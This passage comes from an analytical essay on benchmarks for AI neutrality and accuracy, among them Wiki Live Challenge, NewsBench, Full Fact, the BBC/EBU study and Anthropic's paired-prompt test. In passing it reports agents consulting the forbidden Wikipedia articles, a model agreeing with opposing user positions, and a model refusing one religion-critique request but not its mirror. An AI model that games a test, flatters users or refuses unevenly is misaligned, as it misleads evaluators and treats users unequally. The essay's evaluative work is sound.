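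GPT-4 sometimes made the text worse. In the Steinway caption, one version replaced "noted" with a phrase saying that Brady was widely recognised for his contributions to photography. But a good change that the editor didn't think of scores the same as a bad one, so the 37% is best understood as a measure of how closely GPT-4 imitated editors. Crowdworkers who compared GPT-4's rewrites with the editors' usually preferred GPT-4's.

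### What a single edit can show

The argument that Wikipedia's text has survived years of scrutiny applies much less to individual edits than to articles, because each edit records what one person thought at one moment. Johnson, Liou and colleagues warn against judging edits in isolation. An editor who deletes a paragraph about a scandal may look biased, but the page history might show that the paragraph went into a separate article on the scandal, or that someone restored it soon after. Some edits last only seconds. Whether a word is neutral can also depend on context, because "dictator" may be a slur in one article and an accurate summary of the sources in another.

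One remedy is to have people examine edits more carefully before using them as labels. Hwang and TeBlunthuis are doing this for Wikipedia's three core content policies: neutrality, verifiability and no original research. Their paper *Wiki-Pie* (2026) distinguishes invoking a policy (referring to it) from enacting it (making the article comply with it better), and an editor can do either without the other.

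To decide whether an edit enacts the neutrality policy, their draft protocol takes a coder through a series of questions:

1. Does the edit change encyclopedic content, such as text, images, categories or information boxes? If it doesn't, the answer is no.
2. Does it add, remove or reword content? An edit can do more than one of these.
3. If it adds something, does the addition make the article more neutral, for example by balancing a one-sided passage?
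4. If it removes something, was that material non-neutral, or is the article more neutral without it?
5. If it rewords something, is the new wording more neutral, and not just better style?

Coders don't have to guess what the editor intended. Unlike the Neutrality Corpus, the protocol also covers edits that correct an article's balance, and coders can look at earlier and later edits for context.

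Three research assistants independently coded a sample of 200 edits. The whole team then discussed the disagreements, revised the protocol and repeated the process with a new sample. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC, which corrects for chance as Krippendorff's alpha does but is more reliable when one answer is much more common than the other. Agreement on whether an edit enacted the verifiability policy reached 0.92 after five rounds, and agreement on neutrality was 0.71 after four. Agreement was lower for neutrality because coders had to judge whether an edit made an article fairer, whereas they could check whether it added a citation.

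The team has also started testing models as coders. The best so far, the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-72B, had a macro F1 of 0.90 at recognising when editors invoked the verifiability policy and 0.77 at recognising when they enacted it. A model labelled about 18% of 1,000 random edits as enacting the policy, and only 30% of those as also invoking it.

That last figure matters for the Neutrality Corpus, which includes only edits for which the editor gave neutrality as a reason. If editors who act on neutrality concerns state them just as rarely, the corpus leaves out most of the relevant decisions, and those it includes may involve unusually blatant or contentious cases. Hwang and TeBlunthuis have not yet published the equivalent figures for neutrality.

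Another way to avoid relying on single edits is to apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy without using editors' decisions. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. It uses models from several countries to rate whole articles on a five-point scale, with a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy. The ratings were fairly stable, with 86% unchanged when the researchers reworded the prompt. But models can apply the policy consistently and still differ from editors, as GPT-3.5 and Mistral Medium did, so a test based only on the written policy doesn't have the authority of one based on editors' decisions.

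### Writing whole articles

The clearest way to use editors' collective judgment is to start from articles they have reviewed. *Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares 100 Wikipedia articles with articles that deep research agents wrote on the same subjects. All 100 Wikipedia articles are Good Articles, which means they have passed a review for prose, verifiability, breadth, neutrality, stability and illustration. Wang and colleagues call this grade the pinnacle of Wikipedia's quality, although Featured Article is a higher one.

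Wang and colleagues used only articles created between March and December 2025, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. Of these, 304 had become Good Articles. The researchers ranked the 304 by number of linked sources and how elaborate their structure was, left out simple lists, and chose 100 from 15 subject areas. They collected the agents' versions in December 2025.

The first score is for writing. Wang and colleagues took 39 criteria from Wikipedia's guidelines: 21 on prose, 10 on neutrality and 8 on breadth. One asks whether the article avoids puffery such as "iconic", for example, and another whether it clearly describes fringe views as fringe. An automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads both articles and has to name a winner on each criterion. (The researchers chose it because it agreed best with human annotators.) The score is the agent's share of the wins:

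$$\text{Writing} = \frac{\text{criteria on which the agent's article wins}}{39}$$

averaged over the 100 subjects. A score of 50% therefore means parity with Wikipedia, and a score of 30% means that the judge preferred Wikipedia's article on 70% of the criteria.

The other two scores are about facts. A model extracts a list of facts, F, from the Wikipedia article. For each one, the system finds the ten most relevant statements in the agent's article, G, and another automated check decides whether they confirm it. The system also takes each statement in the agent's article that has a citation, S, and checks it against the cited pages, R:

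$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \text{match}(f, G), \qquad \text{Support} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \text{match}(s, R)$$

Each fact in Wikipedia's article scores 1 if the agent's article matches it and 0 if the fact is missing or contradicted. If Wikipedia's article contains 150 facts and the agent's article confirms 45 of them, coverage is 30%.

Wang and colleagues tested 11 systems. These are the results for eight of them:

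| System | Writing (all 39) | Neutrality | Breadth | Coverage | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.3% | 46.1% | 67.1% | 28.8% | 67.0% |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 53.6% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 21.0% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.2% | 26.1% | 59.9% | 30.8% | 41.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 31.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 25.1% | 57.4% |
| Grok | 28.4% | 24.3% | 35.8% | 20.7% | 60.6% |
| Perplexity | 27.4% | 20.4% | 37.6% | 29.2% | 28.3% |
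| Qwen 3 Max | 25.2% | 27.7% | 40.0% | 22.2% | 61.4% |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 20.7% | 19.4% | 27.3% | 7.1% | 7.3% |

The best systems' writing scores don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that there is a substantial gap between agents and Wikipedia's editors. Gemini 3 Pro and LangChain (an open-source framework for building agents) with GPT-5 both passed 50% on writing, though only LangChain with GPT-5 also passed 50% on neutrality. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in LangChain raised the writing score by 33 points, and developers have since released much stronger models.

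The writing score weights all 39 criteria equally, so avoiding the phrase "survived by" counts as much as representing viewpoints fairly. The judge can't declare a tie, so it must pick a winner on "survived by" even if neither article contains the phrase. Its verdicts on such criteria may just reflect which article it preferred overall. The judge also sees only the two articles, although several neutrality criteria depend on whether the space given to a view matches its treatment in reliable sources. Without those sources, it can only go by prior knowledge or by whether the article seems balanced.

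### Which facts belong in an article

No system covered more than 31% of Wikipedia's facts. For the article on parasitic ants, all the agents got the general definitions, but none found precise figures such as gene counts, and they did badly on the sections about evolutionary relationships and defence. Agents generally wrote better articles about subjects with more page views, probably because the web has more material on them.

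But it's hard to know what a good coverage score is. Gemini 3 Pro covered 29% of Wikipedia's facts, yet the judge preferred its articles to Wikipedia's on 67% of the criteria for breadth. Either the judge judged breadth poorly, or the agents often found other facts that served the subject about as well. Including a relevant fact that Wikipedia's editors left out doesn't raise the coverage score, and including a gene count raises it as much as including the definition of a parasitic ant.

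A useful comparison would be the coverage score of a second good article on the same subject, written independently by people. If a specialist encyclopedia's article on parasitic ants also contained only 40% of Wikipedia's facts, then 31% would be a respectable score. Wang and colleagues report no such figure. Johnson, Liou and colleagues point out more generally that no neutral body of knowledge exists to compare an encyclopedia with. Even Wikipedia's language editions choose independently how to cover a subject, and they differ in their rules and in the sources available to their editors, so an agent could match the German article closely and the English one poorly.

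Contradictions are more worrying than omissions. Between 7.6% and 24.7% of the agents' statements conflicted with Wikipedia's facts, and between 2.9% and 6.9% conflicted with the pages the agents cited. Wang and colleagues treat both as signs of falsehood. A conflict with the cited page is clearly a fault, but a conflict with Wikipedia might mean the agent found a better source. LangChain with GPT-4.1 had the most conflicts with Wikipedia and the fewest with its own sources, so it may have accurately reported what bad sources said. But it cited so little that its low rate of conflict with them is weak evidence of this.

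Other benchmarks divide the work differently. *WIKIGENBENCH* uses 1,320 entries to test whether models can write full-length, cited articles about new events from supplied web documents. Because the model is given the documents, a poor article is easier to attribute to the writing than to the search. *RuWikiBench*, by Grigor'ev and Chernyshev, tests open models separately on choosing sources, planning an article's structure and writing its sections. Even under ideal conditions, the best models did not always organise material as the human authors had. The benchmark uses articles from Ruwiki, a name that can refer either to Russian Wikipedia or to a breakaway copy with its own policies. The choice matters because a model that imitates the copy's editors well would be following different rules from Wikipedia's.

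### Models that have already read the answer

Comparing a model's article with Wikipedia's makes sense only if the model didn't copy Wikipedia's. Wang and colleagues told the agents not to look at Wikipedia, but some did. Perplexity cited the article it was supposed to reproduce for 34% of its statements, Gemini 3 Pro for 23% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 15%. The rate for LangChain with GPT-5 was only 0.09%.

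The researchers removed those statements before calculating coverage. This helps, but it removes only disclosed copying. An agent could still read the Wikipedia article, follow its footnotes and cite the original sources instead. Wang and colleagues don't describe a similar correction for the writing score, so Gemini 3 Pro's 58.3% may be partly due to its use of the articles it was compared with. Copying clearly isn't enough for a high score, though, because Perplexity copied the most and won only 27% of the criteria. The 53.6% scored by LangChain with GPT-5 is more convincing evidence that an agent can match Wikipedia's prose without help from the original.

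A model can also have learned an article during training. Kaffee and Johnson consider this a basic flaw in using Wikipedia for evaluation, because nearly every large model has trained on it and a test may only measure what the model remembers. They cite a finding that models make up more about subjects without a Wikipedia page. The Neutrality Corpus is especially exposed to this problem because both versions of each sentence have been public since 2019 or earlier. The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested still scored low, so this doesn't seem to have helped them, but a stronger model might remember more.

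Kaffee and Johnson recommend using articles written after a model's training data ends, or records of editors' decisions, such as their discussions, that developers don't usually train on. The first option works only if developers disclose when the data ends, and each set of articles is usable only until newer models train on it. A model released in late 2026 may well have trained on the 100 articles in Wiki Live Challenge, so Wang and colleagues plan to keep replacing them. They will have few to choose from, since only 304 of the articles created in those nine months of 2025 had become Good Articles.

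## Taking professional journalists' and analysts' rules as the standard

Wikipedia's editors can take months to agree on how to describe a dispute, which is too slow for judging a chatbot's answer about air strikes that happened this morning. Journalists and intelligence analysts have to decide how to describe events within hours, on incomplete evidence, and then defend their decisions to editors or superiors. Forum AI, the company behind NewsBench, argues that this work teaches them a kind of judgment that other people lack, and that interviewers can draw it out and write it down as rules.

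Goldfarb and colleagues base the argument on psychological research about expertise. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that an expert's intuition is trustworthy if the field has regularities to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Experts also notice different things than novices do. A novice may judge an answer about a medical condition by its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it got the urgency right and whether its confidence matches the evidence. If the same is true of news, adding crowdworkers won't help, because none of them know what to look for.

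Research on the weaknesses of expert judgment supports writing that judgment down as rules. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that simple mechanical rules are often more accurate than clinicians' unaided predictions. Philip Tetlock found that experts tend to do poorly at long-range political forecasting. He later found that forecasters who used structured methods and had their accuracy checked regularly did much better. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that expert judgment is most reliable as an explicit procedure.

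This argument is stronger for facts and sources than for neutrality. A reporter who gets a number wrong will probably hear about it and print a correction. Complaints about slant teach editors much less, because balanced stories draw them too. Some evidence suggests that professionals arrive at similar standards anyway. The BBC/EBU toolkit lists refusing legitimate news questions and letting a prompt's wording sway the answer as faults, and Forum AI's experts object to both.

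### From interviews to rules

Forum AI has spent several hundred hours interviewing experts in various fields. The interviewers show each expert AI-written answers and ask what caught their attention, what they compared it with and what would have changed their mind. Goldfarb and colleagues report that experts from different professions followed a similar sequence. The experts decided what kind of answer the question called for, looked at how the model handled the question's assumptions, checked for signs of quality specific to the field, and then judged the answer as a whole. A small internal group turned these patterns into draft rules and revised the rules until outside experts could apply them consistently.

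NewsBench uses two tiers of experts. Senior practitioners, including former government leaders, set the rules, and specialists, such as an investigative journalist who has covered one beat for decades, apply them to actual responses. Before joining a panel, candidates work through practice cases that test how carefully they reason, not whether they agree with Forum AI. If experts still disagree deeply about a response, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary, so a case that splits the experts gets the same kind of label as an obvious one.

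The 3,135 prompts come from real discussions, experts or a model. Forum AI keeps about two-thirds of them the same from one run to the next so that it can track changes over time. The rest change with the news, and it replaces roughly 500 prompts a month.

### Judging sources and claims

An automated judge sorts each source a response cites into one of six types: primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. It also flags media outlets whose editorial independence a state has compromised. Wilde and colleagues give RT, CGTN, Xinhua and Al Jazeera as examples. The judge does not flag government websites that publish official records, or broadcasters that receive state money but make their own editorial decisions, such as the BBC, NPR and Deutsche Welle. A fixed formula then turns the types and flags into a source score from 0 to 100.

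Classifying sources by type catches some plainly bad choices. Asked about liberals' views of gun regulation, Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, an online firearms retailer, while better responses used polls from Pew and Gallup. But a source's type doesn't show whether the source has an interest in the matter. The White House's account of its own tariffs, which misled Copilot, would presumably count as a primary source. The formula also excludes responses with no citations, so a model could keep its average high by citing nothing when it has only poor sources. Wilde and colleagues plan to add deductions for invented sources and for sources writing outside their competence.

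To measure factuality, a model splits each response into checkable claims, much as VeriScore does, and the judge checks them against the evidence available on the day of the response. The judge marks a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and counts all other claims as true, including those that are ambiguous or that informed people dispute. One borderline case was the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem.

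NewsBench passes undecided claims, which VeriScore counts as failures. Song and colleagues' sample has many such claims, so it scores 55% under VeriScore's rule but would score about 97% under NewsBench's. Fact-checkers have a good reason to use the lenient rule, since they shouldn't call a statement false unless they can show that it is. But the rule also passes invented details that no published source contradicts, so NewsBench probably understates how much a model makes up.

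### Judging neutrality

The neutrality judge first classifies the prompt by type, then applies the rules for that type. Forum AI keeps the full flowchart private but has published its main principles. The prompts below are invented, and all concern restrictions on Iran's missile programme.

| Type of prompt | Example | What a neutral response does |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Which restrictions are still in force? | States the facts, without treating weak evidence as equal to strong evidence |
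| Directed | Write the case for lifting the restrictions. | Makes the case; a refusal fails |
| Loaded | Now that all the restrictions have expired, why does the West keep bullying Iran? | Corrects the premise without overcorrecting |
| Normative | Should the restrictions be lifted? | Presents the positions without steering the reader |
| Open-ended | Is the dispute more complicated than people think? | Describes real complexity, without using "nuance" to disguise a one-sided answer |

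The loaded prompt shows how the principles work together. It contains the false premise that the restrictions had expired, when some had not. Forum AI's reviewers found the same error in a real response. The prompt also uses the pejorative word "bullying". But it isn't directed, because the user asks for an explanation rather than a speech on Iran's behalf.

A response fails if it explains the West's motives without mentioning the surviving restrictions, because it accepts the premise. It also fails if it corrects the premise but then argues that Iran deserves whatever pressure it gets, because that overcorrects. A neutral response would say that some restrictions remain, then explain what Western governments object to and how Iran answers them. It would also attribute both sides' positions in the same way. Writing that Western officials "point out" and Iranian officials "claim" favors the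 Western side, even if every statement in the response is true.

Rating a response in light of its prompt has an advantage over rating the text by itself, which is how researchers rated the sentences in the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus. But the rating then depends heavily on classifying the prompt correctly, because a judge that mistakes a loaded prompt for a directed one will reward the wrong behaviour.

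If a response fails, a separate judge labels it left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. The label depends on which premises the response accepts, what it refuses or omits, and whether it requires more proof from one side.

### How the four models scored

Wilde and colleagues tested the versions current on 10 May 2026.

| Model | Passed neutrality | No false claims | Source quality (0–100) | Lean ratio |
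|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 78.8 | 4.9 to 1, left |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 81.5 | 12.7 to 1, left |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 74.8% | 91.1% | 74.3 | 15.5 to 1, left |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 73.7 | 4.2 to 1, right |

Many of the factual errors were small and hard to notice. Claude attributed two quotations from Adelita Grijalva in an NPR story to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. Gemini gave the increase in Arkansas health insurance premiums as 65% to 67%, but the approved average increase was about 22%.

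Good sources don't guarantee accuracy, as the scores for Claude and ChatGPT show. According to a Forum AI statement quoted in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story, the responses with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors. The four models' averages don't support that stronger claim. Gemini came second and Grok last on both measures, so good sourcing and accuracy look weakly related at most. To support its claim, Forum AI would have to compare well-sourced and badly sourced responses from the same model.

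The results may also be biased in ChatGPT's favour, because the judge that verifies claims runs partly on GPT-5.5, the model being tested, and might well miss mistakes that it would have made itself. ChatGPT's lead is probably too large for this to explain all of it, particularly as the judge can search the web, but a second judge built on another company's model would help show how much of the lead comes from bias.

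### How length affects the pass rate

Longer responses have more chances to include a false claim. If a response contains n claims, and each has the same independent probability p of being false, then

$$P(\text{at least one false claim}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Claude's responses contained 17.03 claims on average, and 4.30% of claims were false. The formula gives

$$1 - (1 - 0.043)^{17.03} \approx 0.53$$

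so about 53% of Claude's responses should contain a false claim. The observed figure was 41.1%. The other models' figures were also below what the formula predicts:

| Model | Claims per response | Claims that are false | Predicted failures | Observed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.03 | 4.30% | 53% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.00 | 3.62% | 50% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.47 | 3.07% | 30% | 24.6% |
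| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 13.86 | 0.85% | 11% | 8.9% |

The most likely explanation is that errors cluster. A model that misreads one table may get five numbers wrong in the same response, which leaves more of its other responses free of errors. Variation in response length also lowers the observed figure, because the formula uses the average length for every response.

Response length accounts for much of the gap between Gemini and Grok. Grok's claims were false only about a fifth more often than Gemini's, but its responses failed about 1.7 times as often. If Gemini had made 19 claims per response at its existing error rate, the formula would predict failures in 45% of its responses instead of 30%. ChatGPT leads despite making more claims than Gemini, because far fewer of them were false.

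Both measures have limits. Someone who will act on everything in a response cares whether any of it is false, but scoring models only by pass rate would encourage developers to make them say less.

### What the lean ratio leaves out

The lean ratio counts only responses that failed the neutrality test and leaned in a recognisable direction. Claude's ratio of 12.7 to 1 means it had 12.7 left-leaning failures for every right-leaning one. Since 82.2% of its responses passed, the ratio doesn't mean that Claude usually leans left.

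The ratio can also make similar models look very different. Claude and Gemini failed about equally often, at 17.8% and 17.0%. If every failure leaned left or right, which would give the largest possible shares, 16.5% of Claude's responses leaned left and 1.3% leaned right, compared with 14.1% and 2.9% of Gemini's. The left-leaning shares are fairly close, and Claude's ratio is higher mainly because it had so few right-leaning failures. The share of responses that lean each way would be easier to interpret, but the paper gives only the ratio.

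The mix of prompts can also affect which way a model appears to lean. ChatGPT agreed with both opposing statements about voter ID laws, so its apparent politics depended on the user's. If it often did this, and more of the loaded prompts came from the left, its failures would lean left even if the model had no slant of its own. Wilde and colleagues used synthetic prompts partly to correct such imbalances, but they break the prompts down only by origin, not by slant.

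The most widely reported figure from NewsBench is even harder to interpret. In its launch post, Forum AI said that a chatbot's answer about the midterm elections had a 90% chance of a material flaw, which it described as a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. According to the Bloomberg story, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. For the 90% figure to be right, at least 54% of answers would have to show a partisan lean or cite a state outlet. That is possible, but across all topics only about 22% failed on neutrality and 15% cited a state outlet. The company's statement to the press referred more broadly to "source selection". If that includes citing commercial sources, which over 45% of all responses did, the 90% figure is much more plausible and much less alarming.

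### Journalists and fact-checkers scoring by hand

Two other evaluations apply professional standards without relying on automated judges. One is by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, and the other is the BBC and EBU study of AI assistants.

| | NewsBench | Full Fact | BBC and EBU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3,135, asked once | 22, asked daily for ten weeks | 30 core questions, asked by each broadcaster |
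| Judges | Automated, following experts' rules | Fact-checkers and data scientists | 271 journalists |
| Criteria | Source quality, factuality, neutrality | Factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency, civic responsibility | Accuracy, sourcing, separating opinion from fact, editorialisation, context |

In August 2026, the charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models in an initial trial had repeated misinformation about fake images and false claims, in some cases even after its own fact-checkers had written about them. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to hold models to the editorial standards it applies to politicians and the media.

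The first results appeared in October 2026 in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. According to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, the project tested five models, so it collected about 7,700 answers if nobody missed a day.

The models gave reliable answers to many of the questions, and none repeated the main misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. Some answers presented old figures or policies as current, and several models described a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. These were the most common faults, and they would matter to someone checking their rights. Answers also varied in how well they attributed claims, and one model did not sustain a coherent answer.

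Asking the same question for ten weeks can show that a model's accuracy varies from day to day, which NewsBench can't detect. If a model is right on half the days, a single run will record it as right or wrong depending on the day. But 22 questions cover very little of what people ask, so Full Fact's results are better evidence of how models fail than of how often they do.

The EBU study was broader, with broadcasters from 18 countries working in 14 languages. They tested the free versions of four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025, using questions that audiences had searched for. The journalists didn't know which assistant had written an answer. On each criterion they chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

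They scored 2,709 answers to the core questions. Of these, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. The shares with a significant issue were:

| Assistant | Any criterion | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

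The accuracy column excludes misquotations, which the journalists rated separately. Gemini had serious sourcing problems far more often than the other assistants but serious factual problems least often, although Copilot and Perplexity had more answers with no factual problems. So the assistants ranked differently on sourcing and accuracy here too, with different judges and older models.

The EBU also judged sourcing quite differently from NewsBench. It checked whether the cited source supported the claims, and an answer with no sources could fail. NewsBench scores the kind of source and leaves out answers that cite none. This difference, along with a newer and more capable version of the model, may explain why Gemini did so badly in 2025 but came second for source quality in 2026.

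The results depended heavily on the choice of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters had to choose the questions well in advance, so the set probably under-represented fast-moving stories, which assistants handle worst.

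The design may also have made the assistants look worse by beginning each question with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a comedy segment, including a joke about an erection, as evidence and attributed it to Radio France. That was a serious mistake, but someone who hadn't asked for Radio France's material might never have seen it.

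The quality checks had the opposite effect. Project teams checked that there was evidence for every significant issue a journalist had reported. They don't seem to have searched as thoroughly for problems the journalists had missed, so the checks were better at removing false alarms than at finding overlooked errors.

The study also gives some evidence of progress. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the BBC's first round of research, published in February 2025, to 37% in the BBC's part of this study. All the assistants tested are now well out of date, so the figures shouldn't be read as current error rates.

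### Secret prompts and paying customers

Outsiders can't rerun NewsBench because Forum AI doesn't publish the prompts or the full flowcharts for neutrality. When the results came out, Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data.

Forum AI replies that developers would otherwise tune their models to the test. That is a good reason to hide the prompts but a poor reason to hide the rules, because if the rules describe good answers, training a model to follow them would improve it. Forum AI calls the flowcharts proprietary, which suggests that it also wants to stop competitors from copying them. It could answer much of the criticism by releasing prompts as it retires them, along with the responses and verdicts. Full Fact publishes its questions and model answers, so anyone can dispute a verdict, but developers can also prepare for the next round.

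Forum AI also has money at stake. According to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025), the company charges a monthly fee for evaluations and offers AI companies training data. Its $3 million in initial funding came partly from the venture fund of Perplexity, which competes with the four companies whose models NewsBench tested. Some of the experts are paid, and others own shares in Forum AI.

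Campbell Brown, the former television anchor who runs Forum AI, replies that without outside evaluation, AI companies are "grading their own homework". Goldfarb and colleagues compare outside evaluation to auditing, since no company can credibly audit its own accounts. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, by the political economist Andrew Hall, adds that evaluators should also be independent of the government, which has its own interest in how chatbots describe politics.

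These are good arguments for outside evaluation, but they don't show that Forum AI is free of conflicts. Auditors take fees from the companies they audit, which is why someone else sets their rules. A company that sells both tests and remedies gains if the tests reveal faults, and loses if the results offend its customers. It isn't clear which pressure is stronger, and there is no evidence that either has changed NewsBench's results. The broadcasters aren't disinterested either. In its report, the EBU complains that assistants divert readers from publishers and calls for publishers to have more control over their content.

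### Whose professional judgment?

Even a disinterested panel would have to make choices that other professionals might reject. Qatar's government funds Al Jazeera, for example, but the network says it is editorially independent. Forum AI's rule reasonably depends on who controls editorial decisions, not on who provides the funding. But Wilde and colleagues list Al Jazeera beside RT and Xinhua without saying why, and all the publicly funded broadcasters they name as independent are Western.

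Forum AI reported that 35% of responses to foreign policy prompts cited at least one state-controlled outlet. Most of its examples involve Chinese or Russian outlets. In one, Claude cited the *Global Times* on what form of government the United States has. But the rule also requires the judge to flag Al Jazeera. If it does, an answer about Gaza that cites Al Jazeera alongside Reuters would count too. Without a breakdown by outlet, readers can't tell how many of these responses most editors would object to.

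Hall's complaint about Al Jazeera is easier to accept. He describes a ChatGPT answer that relied entirely on the network's reporting to explain why the United States and Israel had bombed Iran. Relying on one outlet for a contested question would be a fault whichever outlet it was, so an evaluator could penalise the answer without deciding who controls Al Jazeera.

Wilde and colleagues accept that their neutrality rules are debatable and don't claim they are the only or best ones. Professional norms vary. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* describes a workshop at which 23 journalists tried to design a news benchmark. They found it hard to generalise newsroom tasks because editorial settings differ so much.

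NewsBench's measure of political lean also covers only the American left and right. A response that accepted the premise about the West "bullying" Iran would fail the neutrality test, but it might be classed as having no clear lean, because hostility to American foreign policy is found on both sides. It would then not count toward the lean ratio. Forum AI plans to add other dimensions, such as Western versus non-Western and globalist versus anti-globalist.

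Extra dimensions won't be enough if the panel is too narrow. Forum AI recruits from both American parties, and its experts include Larry Summers, a Democratic former Treasury secretary, and Kevin McCarthy, a Republican former Speaker of the House. Such a panel should catch rules that favour one party, but it is less likely to catch assumptions that both parties' leaders share, perhaps including which foreign broadcasters count as independent. MJRC's *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics* offers an alternative, with experts rating answers about the politics, history and social policy of 15 countries for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone. Forum AI could find out how many of its gold labels depend on an American point of view by having a panel from several of those countries rate its test responses.

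## Measuring neutrality as equal treatment of opposing requests

An evaluator testing for equal treatment only checks whether a model gives equally good help with opposing requests. This requires less agreement than writing rules for a fair answer, for which experts must first agree on what a fair answer looks like. Many earlier researchers instead gave models political questionnaires to identify the models' political leanings.

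### Political questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements about economic and social issues. Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers place the respondent on an economic axis and a social axis.

Röttger and colleagues (2024) examined this practice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* and found that models often chose none of the four answers unless the prompt forced them to pick one. The forced answers changed with the wording of that instruction and with small rephrasings of the statements, and again when the models could reply in their own words. Röttger and colleagues objected that people rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so a forced "agree" is weak evidence of what the model would write for someone who wanted help with an essay. To build a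 more realistic test, Lim and Röttger (2026) wrote 36,000 prompts that ask models to write about 60 American and Chinese political issues.

Questionnaires also need a midpoint. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody has argued that the zero point of such a test is neutral. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a commenter asked whether a future GPT that scored exactly in the middle would be neutral or just biased towards centrism. Another commenter replied that forced answers reveal underlying tendencies, but that a model's replies in realistic conversations depend mainly on how well it can compensate for those tendencies.

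### Why mirrored requests need no midpoint

Suppose one person asks a language model for help arguing that the government should expand public health insurance, and another asks for help arguing for cuts. If the model gives the first person three detailed paragraphs and the second a few bullet points, it has treated the second person worse. An evaluator can see this without knowing how much insurance the government should provide or where the political centre lies. People who disagree about insurance can still agree that the treatment was unequal, and the method still works if public opinion changes.

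Comparing answers can also reveal bias that neither answer shows alone. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and made the same request about Islam. For Christianity, the model listed ten kinds of harm, including the concealment of abuse and support for colonialism. For Islam, it declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and instead criticised particular laws, movements and interpretations. Both answers warned against condemning all believers, and either might look reasonable by itself, but the model applied its rule about "any religion" only to Islam.

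### How Anthropic builds and scores its pairs

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) presents the most detailed test of this kind. It describes the aim as respecting the user's independence, which a model undermines if it argues more persuasively for one side or refuses to engage with some arguments.

Anthropic's documentation, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, describes how the company built the pairs. The researchers divided 60 broad areas of American politics, such as abortion and police reform, into 150 topics with two opposing positions each. For each topic, they used nine types of task, including persuasive essays, questions about supporting research, and funny stories that argue a point, which produced 1,350 pairs.

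An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores the answers on three measures:

- Even-handedness is whether the two answers are similarly helpful. For arguments, the judge compares evidence and persuasiveness. For explanations, it compares thoroughness, clarity and accuracy, and for creative writing, originality and quality.
- Opposing perspectives is whether an answer acknowledges counterarguments, caveats or uncertainty. The scale runs from 1, a confident argument, to 5, an answer so hedged that its position is hard to find.
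- Refusals is whether the model failed to do what the user asked. An answer that complies but adds a warning is not a refusal.

The news site eWeek illustrated the method with a pair about the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded health coverage. In eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks the model to argue that the law strengthens healthcare, and the other that it weakens it. Suppose the first answer cites coverage figures and tells a patient's story, while the second complains about premiums in general terms and keeps conceding that the law has helped people. With invented numbers, the scoring would go like this:

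1. The judge reads both answers and chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". The score uses the probability that the judge gives each option. Say these are 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40.
2. The pair counts as even-handed only if "similarly helpful" gets at least 0.5, so this pair fails. A pair at 0.51 would pass, and would count as much as one at 0.99.
3. The judge rates each answer's hedging separately. If the probability of a 4 or 5 is 0.10 for the first answer and 0.70 for the second, the average is 0.40, and the pair doesn't count as acknowledging opposing perspectives.
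4. Refusals work the same way. Both answers made the argument, so the average is close to zero.

The average in the third step doesn't show which answer had the caveats. A model that hedged both answers moderately could also average 0.40. The even-handedness measure may distinguish these cases, but the headline score doesn't indicate which side got the better answer.

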